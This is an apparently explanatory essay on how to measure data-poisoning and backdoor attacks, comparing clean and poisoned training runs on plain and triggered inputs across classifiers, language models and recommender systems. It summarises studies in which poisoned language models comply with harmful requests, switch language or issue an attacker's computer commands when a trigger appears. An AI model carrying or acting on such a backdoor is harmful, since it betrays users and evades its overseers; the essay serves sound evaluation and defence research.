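# Measuring the effect of a data-poisoning attack by testing on clean and corrupted data in one run

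## What a single run can and cannot show

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker changes what a machine-learning system does by altering or adding training records, or by tampering with the feedback that a training environment returns. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that writes signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Few cases have been documented outside research. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On another occasion, a batch of similar ransomware samples led the malware service VirusTotal to misclassify a whole ransomware family. All of these systems kept learning after release, which is how attackers could reach them.

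NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks lower a system's performance on everything, until it is no longer worth using. Targeted attacks change the output only on a small number of chosen test cases. Backdoor attacks tie some behaviour to a trigger in the input, such as a patch on an image or an odd phrase in a sentence, and the system behaves normally when the trigger is absent. An evaluator needs different measurements to detect each type. Availability attacks usually show in standard measures such as accuracy, because the damage is large and general. A targeted attack on five images out of ten thousand changes accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, and a backdoor may not change it at all.

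Even without poisoning, every trained system makes mistakes, and some of them are the ones an attacker would want. To measure how much of the bad behaviour the poison caused, an evaluator has to subtract the mistakes that would have happened anyway, and a single training run seldom provides all the numbers needed to do so.

### Corrupted training data and corrupted test data

"Performance on corrupted data" can mean how well a system does after learning from corrupted records or how well it does when given corrupted inputs. The literature often mixes the two. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) aims to make the field's terms more consistent, and its formal notation does distinguish the two meanings. But a sentence in its introduction describes a model that trains on "poisoned data" and then misbehaves on "poisoned data",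 where the first phrase refers to training records and the second to test inputs that carry the trigger. It is safest to reserve "poison" for training data and to call test inputs plain or triggered.

Two measures follow from this. Clean performance is a system's score on unaltered test data, whatever it learned from. For a classifier that is ordinary accuracy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of corrupted test cases on which the system does what the attacker wanted. In slightly simplified form, the definition that Fendley and colleagues give is

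ASR = (1/n) Σ F(yᵢ, M(T(xᵢ)))

where T adds the trigger to test input xᵢ, M is the trained model, yᵢ is the true answer, and F equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the attacker wants one particular label, F is 1 whenever the model gives that label. If any wrong answer will do, F is 1 for every error, and then a model with 90% accuracy starts at an ASR of about 10% before the trigger has had any effect.

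Even with a single target label, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how a paper treats test images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "cat", any competent model labels pictures of cats "cat", so the attack appears to succeed on them even if it had no effect. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) leaves the target class out of the triggered test set. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) instead subtracts the share of triggered images whose true label already matches the attacker's. On a balanced ten-class test set, a perfect backdoor scores 100% by the first method and 90% by the second if the second keeps all ten classes, so ASRs from different papers may not be comparable to within ten points.

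### Four cells and three contrasts

Training can be clean or poisoned, and test inputs can be plain or triggered, which gives the table four cells. Each cell has an invented number showing how often a classifier gives the attacker's label to inputs that belong to other classes.

| Invented example | Plain inputs | Triggered inputs | Triggered minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained model | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
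| Poisoned model | 2% | 61% | 59 points |
| Poisoned minus clean-trained | 1 point | 57 points | 56 points |

One poisoned run fills only the poisoned model's two cells. The evaluator can use them to compute the within-run contrast, the difference between one trained system's behaviour on corrupted and on clean test data, which here is 61 − 2 = 59 points. Both figures come from the same weights, so the subtraction removes any general lean this model has towards the attacker's label, including any lean that arose by chance in training. It does not remove the effect the trigger would have without poisoning, since a patch hides pixels and an odd phrase makes a sentence unusual. In the example, the clean-trained model gives the attacker's label 3 points more often when the trigger is present.

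The between-run contrast compares a poisoned model with a clean-trained model on the same test data. On triggered inputs, the poisoned model gives the attacker's label 61% of the time and the clean-trained model 4%, a difference of 57 points. Because both models are tested on the same triggers, the subtraction removes any effect the trigger has on a model that wasn't poisoned. The difference still includes any accidental differences between the two training runs and the poisoned model's general lean toward the attacker's label, which it gives to 2% of plain inputs, compared with 1% for the clean-trained model.

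The difference of differences subtracts both the trigger's natural effect and the general lean: (61 − 2) − (4 − 1) = 56 points, or equally (61 − 4) − (2 − 1). This figure measures how much the poison strengthened the link between trigger and behaviour. The poison's total effect on triggered inputs is 61 − 4 = 57 points, which includes the extra point of general lean because the poison caused that too. A single poisoned run gives only 61 − 2 = 59 points, which is close to the other two figures here because the clean-trained model reacts so little to the trigger.

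A model trained only on clean data sometimes gives the attacker's label to a large share of inputs that contain the trigger. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested text classifiers on triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a literary style. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled by sentiment, a clean-trained BERT model (a widely used language model of the time) gave the attacker's label to 25.46% of sentences with the structural trigger, compared with 98.18% for the poisoned model. With style triggers, the rate for clean-trained models was 79% to 85%. The most extreme case came from a hate-speech dataset, where sentences rewritten as song lyrics had an attack success rate of 90.93% on the poisoned BERT and 90.75% on the clean one, so the poison accounted for only 0.18 percentage points. An evaluator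 with only the poisoned run would have seen the 91% and, in all likelihood, a far lower rate on plain sentences, and would have attributed nearly all of the difference to the backdoor.

Shen and colleagues trace the inflated figures to two causes. Rewriting a sentence sometimes changed its meaning so that the attacker's label became correct, and about a fifth of the poetry-style test sentences from SST-2 were unlike anything in the training data. They propose reporting the absolute difference between the poisoned and clean runs on triggered inputs, which they call ASRD. Taking the absolute value is a small mistake, because if a poisoned run scored three points below the clean one, ASRD would count those points as attack strength.

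For images, the same correction tends to be smaller. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) reports each ASR next to that of a classifier trained on clean data. The clean classifier's ASR was 11.60% on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs), 3.86% on the traffic signs of GTSRB and 2.49% on those of CALISA. These datasets have 10, 43 and 40 classes, so much of this could come from target-class images getting their correct label. That cannot fully explain the rates, because a second clean baseline for CALISA was only 0.70%.

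The model also needs to be scored on clean inputs, which for language models means collecting control outputs to the same prompts without the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one poisoned text generator produced the target output on 89% of triggered prompts and on 18% of the same prompts without the trigger. The paper attributes the 18% to the model complying with some harmful requests anyway. The attack success rate of 89% includes that compliance, and subtracting the 18% removes it, leaving a difference of 71 points. Testing a clean-trained model on the same untriggered prompts would show whether the poison contributed to the 18%.

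Sometimes the choice of contrast hardly matters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured all four cells for language models that issue computer commands. The clean-trained models never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, and after the later training stages the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free prompts. With three cells at or near zero, every contrast equals the ASR to within a fraction of a percentage point. This would not hold for a two-label classifier, which often outputs the attacker's label by accident, whereas a language model does not produce such a specific command by accident.

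### Where ordinary variation comes from

Each cell holds an estimate, and repeating the experiment would give a different one. The main reason is usually the seed, the number that starts a program's random generator and so fixes the initial weights, the data order and any sampling. An experimenter can also vary the data order alone by giving it a separate generator. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five language models that differed in both initial weights and data order had a standard deviation in loss (the error that training minimises) of 0.0082. Varying only the weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order gave 0.0072. If the two sources added up as independent variances, the total would be about 0.0105. The measured total is lower because their effects overlap, though all these figures are rough, with only five models per condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports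 the same pattern for an image generator with three sources of randomness.

For image classifiers trained to completion, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that a single source of randomness produced as much variance between runs as all three sources it examined together. Fixing the data order while letting the initial weights vary therefore removes almost none of that variance. Evaluators also cannot pick out a good set of initial weights or a good data order and reuse it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders, and a seed's score did not predict how its weights would do with other orders or how its order would do with other weights. The result depended on the combination, though each combination was run only once.

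Clean performance can stay steady across runs while ASR varies. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initial weights and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar inputs, but both changed how models behaved on unfamiliar ones. A triggered input is unfamiliar to any model that has not learned the trigger. In the work of Hu and colleagues on agents, the poisoned models averaged within one point of the clean model on ordinary benchmarks after pretraining, at every size. Yet three poisoned runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed ended with ASRs between 24.4% and 83.5%, averaged over prompts on which the model had 32 attempts and needed one success. A confident conclusion about the attack from any one of these runs would have depended heavily on the seed. The clean-trained baselines were also single runs, which matters little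 when the baseline ASR is zero but would matter a lot if it were 40%.

The choice of target label is another source of variation, because some labels are easier to reach than others. For example, a model that already mistakes shirts for T-shirts will classify more triggered shirts as "T-shirt" than as "trouser", whether or not it was poisoned. A result for one target and one seed is therefore a single sample from the possible targets and seeds.

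The last source of uncertainty is the finite test set, the only one that a formula handles well. If a model has a true rate p and the evaluator scores n independent inputs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that this binomial model matched the noise in measured test accuracy well. For the invented 61% on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 1.5 points. The difference of differences combines four measured rates, and with 1,000 separate inputs in each cell its standard error is about 1.7 points. These standard errors apply only to the models already trained and do not include the variation between seeds, even with a million test inputs. Measuring seed variance requires more runs, although paired runs, in which the clean and the poisoned training share a seed, can remove some of it from the comparison.

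A poison's measured effect also depends on the other data in the training set, and this influence is not random. Alex and colleagues found that a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger failed completely on GTSRB when it was the only poison in the training data, but exceeded a 90% attack success rate when the data also contained other attackers' poison.

### Label flipping and a backdoor on the same images

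In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) show how the type of poisoning determines which cell changes. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets: MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format. They tested two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They trained each model once on clean data, then once for each type of poison at each of three rates, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training set. Label flipping gave random wrong labels to the chosen images. The backdoor tied a small white square in the corner to class 0. The results at 20% were as follows.

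| Dataset and model | Accuracy, clean run | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | ASR, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
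| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Flipping labels lowered the linear models' clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. This attack has no trigger, so there is no triggered column to compare within a run, and the finding depends entirely on comparison with the clean run. The poisoned score alone would not reveal the attack, since logistic regression with a fifth of its labels flipped scored 83.00% on MNIST, only one point below the SVM with no labels flipped.

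Label flipping barely changed the random forest's accuracy. The forest lost 0.75 points on MNIST, which is 15 of 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST it lost 0.70 points with 5% of labels flipped but only 0.20 with 20%, although more poison should not do less damage. The SVM's losses on Fashion-MNIST were also irregular, at 5.15, 6.60 and 6.00 points as the poison increased. At around 90% accuracy, the binomial standard error for a test set of this size is 0.7 points, and Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed throughout. Their results show that label flipping hurt the linear models, but differences of less than a point are too small to interpret.

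In the backdoor runs on MNIST, clean accuracy stayed within 1.15 points of the clean run for every model and amount of poison, and in two runs with the least poison it was very slightly higher. The largest drop in any backdoor run was 3.30 points, for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 96.67% and 100% in all eighteen backdoor runs. An evaluator who measured only clean accuracy would have passed nearly all of these models.

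The study doesn't show exactly how much of that ASR the poison caused, because it reports clean accuracy for both kinds of training but ASR only for the poisoned models. It also reports accuracy on plain images, while the within-run contrast needs the share of them that get label 0. The error counts put an upper limit on that share. About 1,800 test images belong to classes other than 0, and the backdoored SVM in the Fashion-MNIST row of the table made 533 errors. If every error were a wrong "0", the rate on plain images would be 30%, so the within-run contrast is at least 69 points. For the random forest on MNIST with 5% poison, the same reasoning gives at least 94 points.

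The clean-trained models' response to the white square has no such bound, and for the linear models it might not be negligible. Both linear models scale each pixel by its spread in the training data. A corner pixel that is dark in almost every picture has a tiny spread, so a white square there could become an extreme value that pushes even a clean-trained model towards class 0 or some other class. It is hard to believe that this would bring all six clean-trained models anywhere near 97%, so the backdoor is surely real. Its exact size is still unknown, and with one seed and one target class, the range from 96.67% to 100% reflects differences between models, datasets and doses, not how much the results would vary if the run were repeated. Filling the missing cell would have taken no new training, since the clean models and the stamped test images already existed. More seeds would also have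 taken little compute, at 8,000 small images per run, whereas Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on sixteen processors to pretrain their largest model once.

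## Language models: comparing outputs with and without the trigger

Training large language models is expensive, so researchers may measure an attack on the poisoned model alone, without training a clean one for comparison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and data size, the training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, which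 made 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. These two requirements differ greatly in practice, because 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

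### Measuring gibberish

Gibberish has no label to count, so the experiment used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens. Random tokens are hard to predict even for a model that has learned to produce them, so gibberish scores high.

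Souly and colleagues had each poisoned model continue 300 prompts from documents outside its training data, once with the prompts unchanged and once with the trigger appended. They call the continuations without the trigger control generations. The measured effect is a within-run contrast, the average perplexity with the trigger minus the average without it. They counted an attack as successful if this difference exceeded 50, because the text was visibly degraded at that level. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the difference exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

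The threshold of 50 is a judgement about how the text looks, not a statistical test, but the successful attacks exceeded it by so much that its exact value hardly matters. The averaging is a bigger weakness, because an evaluator can't tell from the average how often the trigger works. If 6 of the 300 continuations had a perplexity of 10,000 and the rest did not change, the average would still rise by about 200.

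The graphs show the average of the three seeds, with a band from the lowest result to the highest. If the runs are independent, a fourth has an even chance of landing outside the band, so the band doesn't show the full range of likely results. Souly and colleagues point out that with 500 documents the bands for all model sizes overlap throughout training. Overlap alone is weak evidence that two effects are equal, since noisy results can overlap even when the effects differ. It is stronger evidence here because the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack should have weakened considerably if its effect depended on the share of poison.

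Subtracting the perplexity of the control generations roughly removes a model's general quality from the comparison, because a weak model writes poor text with or without the trigger. But if the poison also made the untriggered text worse, the control perplexity would go up, and the subtraction would make the attack look slightly weaker than it was. Like any within-run contrast, the measure also includes any effect the trigger would have on an unpoisoned model.

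The failed attacks help with this last problem. Models trained on 100 poisoned documents were tested in the same way with the same trigger, and their perplexity did not rise enough to count as a success, so the string by itself is unlikely to account for much of a rise above 200. Harm to untriggered text can't be checked this way, because Souly and colleagues report no unpoisoned counterparts to the 72 models. One unpoisoned run for each of the eight combinations would have filled both missing cells of the four-cell table and added a ninth to the training compute.

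### A similar but wrong trigger

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They reported three percentages instead of perplexity. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs in which the model does not switch language when the trigger is absent. The ASR is the share in which it switches when the trigger is present. Near-trigger accuracy is the share in which it does not switch after a phrase that only resembles the trigger.

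"Clean accuracy" here has the unusual meaning of the share of trigger-free inputs that don't produce the attacker's behaviour, so a model could forget most of what it knew and still score 100%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the complementary figure, the share of trigger-free inputs that do produce the behaviour, and calls it by the clearer name "ASR on clean inputs".

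The trigger was three Latin-looking words, and foreign words in an English text could plausibly push a language model towards another language even without poisoning. The near-trigger test checks for this by replacing the trigger with a similar phrase. If the model keeps writing in English, neither the interruption nor the look of the words is enough to cause the switch. An unpoisoned model would presumably treat both phrases alike because it has learned nothing about either, so high near-trigger accuracy partly makes up for the lack of a model trained on clean data.

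Low near-trigger accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may naturally react to odd phrases or the backdoor may have spread to phrases like the trigger. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on a few entirely poisoned batches, clean accuracy did not change but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. It soon recovered to nearly 100% once training returned to clean data. This suggests that the poison caused the drop, since a natural reaction to odd phrases would probably have persisted.

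The choice of control changes the measured effect. In a third set of experiments, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger was present. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger, 7% of those containing the similar phrase and none of the plain requests. Within this run, the trigger therefore raised compliance by 96 percentage points compared with plain requests and by 89 points compared with the similar phrase. The 89-point difference is the better measure of the exact trigger's effect, while the 96-point difference better reflects what the attacker gains by adding the trigger to a request.

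Hu and colleagues, who studied agents that issue computer commands, used a control that changes only the trigger. In one test, they put the trigger in a short block of text, such as a chat message or part of a log, and attached the block to an unrelated task. The control prompt had the same block with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger. Souly and colleagues instead deleted the trigger in their control generations, which does not rule out that any added string would have had some effect.

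Rates with and without the trigger also need to be compared over the same number of attempts. After all training stages, Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the attacker's command in 50.9% of single attempts with their more effective trigger, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Without a trigger, they report a rate of at most 0.06%, but only for single attempts. If those cases were independent and spread evenly over prompts, a rate of 0.06% would become 1.9% over 32 attempts. That is negligible beside 92.7%, but close to the 2.1% that the weakest of their main attacks reached in 32 attempts, on the smallest model after the same stages.

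### When to measure

Fendley and colleagues define the persistence of an attack as the ASR after some later change to the model, such as further training or a defence. Souly and colleagues measured this by training poisoned models further on clean data only. Three Pythia runs that had used different mixtures of poisoned and clean data started with an ASR of about 100%, which then fell slowly and at a different pace in each run. One run's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on when they are tested.

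In the Llama experiments, the ASR fell to nearly zero after training on 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour needed far fewer examples. For a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the German backdoor, 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30%. An evaluator would seldom have such examples, because choosing them requires knowing what the attacker taught the model.

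A backdoor can also become stronger after the poisoning has ended, so an early test may show almost no effect. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of general text. With their more effective trigger, the three largest models then had ASRs between 1.3% and 85.0% in 32 attempts, with an average of 30.2%. After the next stage, in which the models learned to follow instructions from clean examples, the average was 92.0% and the lowest was 83.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figures to the test's chat format, which the models had not yet learned.

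Souly and colleagues last measured their 72 models at the end of the first stage of training. The rise above 200 therefore applies to models that no developer would release as an assistant without further training, and the later experiments suggest that this training could increase or reduce the rise. A model trained on clean data would need to go through the same later stages to remain a fair baseline, because those stages also change how a model responds to odd strings.

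### Unpoisoned models in the appendices

Souly and colleagues compare poisoned and unpoisoned models in their smaller experiments. One Pythia model followed the original training schedule of 143,000 batches, except that five batches near the end were poisoned. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, its accuracy differed from the original model's by at most 1.0 percentage point. When the team re-ran the tests on the original model, one score differed from the published figure by 1.5 points, so any harm from the poison was too small to detect. The two models are close to a matched pair, but the comparison includes only one poisoned model.

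The comparison for Llama shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Each score comes from 100 questions.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless but alarming-looking requests), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

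The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC Easy than the original model, but 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. Fine-tuning itself lowered the scores, partly because the training examples contained no multiple-choice questions and the models became worse at answering with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. If so, the 25-point difference came from the training data and not from the backdoor. Because there was only one model of each kind, the random seed could also have contributed.

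These tables cover behaviour without the trigger. The other missing cell, an unpoisoned model's response to the trigger, appears in a series of GPT-3.5-turbo runs in which the number of poisoned examples went from 0 to 180. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their GPT-3.5-turbo results is

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for n training examples, of which β contain poison. With 1,000 examples and no poison, it gives an ASR of 0.2%. That is a value from a fitted curve, with a typical error of nearly a percentage point, but it agrees with what one would expect, since English questions seldom get German answers by accident.

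For harm to untriggered text during pretraining, a later study supplies the between-run contrast. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison that taught either gibberish or a switch to French. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, training length and schedule, and computed

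Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where ε is the share of poison in the training tokens and both perplexities come from the same clean text. A Δ of 0.05 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher. Δ grew with the share of poison, roughly as a power law Cεᵃ, and both C and a changed with model size and over the course of training.

Extending this curve down to the amounts that Souly and colleagues used would be risky, because Halder and colleagues deliberately chose larger shares of poison to make the general damage visible. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε and the clean model is at its optimum, the harm should normally grow as ε², so a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the harm. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions fails in real training. The harm from 250 documents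 is probably still tiny.

Δ also includes the harm from training on less clean text, which is unrelated to the poison's content. Halder and colleagues inserted poison among the clean documents but kept the total number of training tokens equal, so a poisoned model was trained on fewer clean tokens than its unpoisoned counterpart.

### Subtracting the clean model's success rate

The attack success rate difference (ASRD) of Shen and colleagues is useful for fixed trigger words as well as for sentence structures and literary styles. On two datasets, BERT models trained with fixed trigger words had an attack success rate of 100%, while models trained on clean data had rates of 8.92% and 8.24%.

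Ordinary classification errors can explain a baseline of this size. With two classes, every mistake on the inputs that the attacker wants to change counts as a successful attack, so *WeDef* (2022), a paper on defending text classifiers, estimates an unpoisoned model's ASR as 1 − accuracy. This estimate assumes that the model ignores the trigger and makes mistakes equally often on both classes, but either assumption may be false.

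*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where the shortcut fails. One task was to decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and the attacker wanted flawed code to pass as safe. The unpoisoned model was right 63.1% of the time, so the shortcut gives a baseline of 36.9%. The measured baselines, which Lee and colleagues call the clean-model reference, were between 50.8% and 63.4%. The table shows these baselines beside the ASR when 0.1% of the training data was poison and the attacker chose the samples at random, with standard deviations between runs.

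| Trigger in the code | Clean-model reference | ASR, poisoned models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | 56.71% ± 0.14 | 60.59% ± 6.97 | 3.88 points |
| Varying statement with no effect | 55.83% ± 1.93 | 58.26% ± 9.47 | 2.43 points |
| Check that always passes | 50.78% ± 2.71 | 57.37% ± 7.10 | 6.59 points |
| Renamed function | 63.43% ± 5.95 | 89.18% ± 3.75 | 25.75 points |
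| Number written as a calculation | 58.13% ± 1.04 | 53.80% ± 5.73 | −4.33 points |

Only the renamed function shows a large effect, so an ASR of about 60% is not enough to show that an attack works. In the last row, the poisoned models did worse for the attacker than the unpoisoned ones, which ASRD would hide because it takes an absolute value.

In doubtful cases, Lee and colleagues see no clear evidence of a backdoor if the average ASR is no higher than the reference plus the reference's standard deviation. This rule excludes the last row, but it is too lenient because it ignores the variation among the poisoned runs. The second row exceeds the threshold by half a point. With five poisoned runs, the standard error of its average is 9.47/√5, or about 4.2 points, which is more than its entire 2.43-point difference from the reference.

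Some researchers try to correct the attack success rate (ASR) without training a clean model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only test cases that the poisoned model got right before the trigger was added. This excludes mistakes the model would have made without the trigger. But if rewriting a sentence as a song lyric to add the trigger would make even a clean classifier mislabel it, the error still counts as a successful attack.

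## Recommender systems: scoring genuine users apart from injected ones

Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models on prompts from outside the training data, but evaluators usually have to test a recommender system on the same people it learned from, because its task is to predict what those people will want next. An attacker who wants to promote a product can open fake accounts and have them buy or rate things, which adds their profiles to the training data. If an evaluator then scores the system on all its users, the score includes its predictions for the fake accounts.

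A common measure of such an attack is the hit ratio, the share of users who get the promoted item among their top K recommendations. For one target item t, the definition in Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey of the field, comes to

HR@K = (1/|U|) Σ 1[t ∈ Rec_K(u)]

where U is the set of users, Rec_K(u) is the list of K items that user u gets, and the bracket counts 1 if the target is on the list and 0 if it isn't.

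### Which users to count

Wang and colleagues average over all users. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) count only genuine users who have not yet interacted with the target.

Every fake user in a promotion attack has the target item in its profile. If the system sometimes recommends items already in a user's profile, most fake users may be recommended the target, and counting them raises the hit ratio even if no real user sees the target. In the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, the number of fake users was 3% of the number of real ones, so counting them could add up to 2.9 percentage points. If the system never repeats an item, fake users can't be recommended the target, and counting them lowers the hit ratio slightly. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts only real users. Its attacks added at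 most 0.1% fake users, so counting them would change the hit ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points, but some of the hit ratios it reports are lower than that.

Genuine users who already know the item cause a similar problem. If 40% of users have seen a film and the system never recommends films a user has already seen, even a perfect attack can reach only 60% of users. The evaluator should identify these users from their histories before the attack, because some attackers add the target item to genuine users' histories, which would make those users appear to know it already.

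To measure clean performance, *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside its test data before adding any poison. If an evaluator adds the poison first and splits the data afterwards, the test set will contain some fake purchases, and a model that has learned the poison will score higher for predicting them.

Researchers know which users are fake because they made them, but the operator of a real platform would have to guess. Zhang and colleagues tried a fraud detector set to flag 1% of genuine users. It caught at most 1.2% of the injected ones, which is hardly better than flagging users at random. Scoring only accounts created before the suspected attack would probably be safer.

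### Predicted ratings and places on the list

Some recommender systems predict the rating that a user would give an item. For these, evaluators also use the prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating:

PS = (1/|U|) Σ (r′ᵤₜ − rᵤₜ)

where rᵤₜ is the clean model's prediction for user u and r′ᵤₜ is the poisoned model's. Fake users drop out automatically, since the clean model has no prediction for them.

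Prediction shift is defined as a difference between the attacked and clean runs, but the hit ratio is a rate within one run, so the evaluator still has to subtract the clean run's rate from it. Yang and colleagues compare eleven attacks on three systems that use only ratings, but give no unattacked result for them. Even the crudest attack, which fills fake profiles at random, had a hit ratio of 26.5% on one system for musical instruments. With 900 items and ten places on each list, the average item has a hit ratio of about 1.1%, so the attack probably had some effect. But a popular item could start far above the average, so the comparison ranks the attacks without showing how large an effect any of them had.

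Prediction shift and hit ratio can also disagree. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests seven attacks on a rating-based system for pet supplies. The "segmented" attack raised the targets' predicted ratings by 0.87 points on average, the least of the seven, but had the highest hit ratio, 11.6%. The attack with the largest prediction shift, 1.03 points, had a hit ratio of 9.3%. An item gets onto a list by outranking other items, so a rise from 4.6 to 4.7 stars may help it more than a rise from two to three. The segmented attack also gave the lowest possible rating to randomly chosen products, which may have pushed some of the target's competitors down. The hit ratio is more relevant for an attacker who wants the product to be seen.

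### Difference or ratio

Even with a clean run for comparison, the measured size of an attack's effect depends on how the evaluator compares the runs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, promoted films of varying popularity on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of about a million film ratings. Their attack adds two films to each genuine user's history and uses no fake users, so leaving out injected accounts would not remove any of the poison.

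The score, NDCG@10, is higher when the target is nearer the top of the list. With a single target, each user's score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the target is in the top ten and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. The table shows the results for SASRec, a model that processes a user's history in order, with five target films in each group.

| Target films | Clean run | Poisoned run | Difference | Ratio |
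|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (top fifth) | 0.217 | 0.931 | 0.714 | 4.3 |
| Middling | 0.034 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 5.6 |
| Rare (bottom fifth) | 0.008 | 0.121 | 0.113 | 15 |

The attack works best on popular films when measured by difference and on rare films when measured by ratio. The difference is closer to what the attacker gains in views. The ratio shows how much the attack changed the item's position, but it is unstable when the baseline is small; rounding alone could put the last ratio anywhere between 14 and 16. The difference is capped because a score can't exceed 1, so the popular films could gain at most 0.783.

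The result for rare films may be unreliable. Du and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, and in the other nineteen combinations the attacked score for rare items was never above 0.014. The 0.121 is an average over five films, so one film that rose to about 0.57 could explain it, or it could be a misprint. With the other three models on MovieLens-1M, popular films gained more than rare ones by both measures. The reversal between popular and moderately popular films is more reliable because it appears with all four models.

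When the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. The baseline was zero for every review-based system that Yang and colleagues tested. It was also zero for the hit ratios of Mao and colleagues on Amazon Books, where their attack reached 1.14% on one model. The hit ratios in their main results for that dataset are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably means 12 users out of 1,050. Publishing both rates and the counts behind them lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

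### Harm to other recommendations

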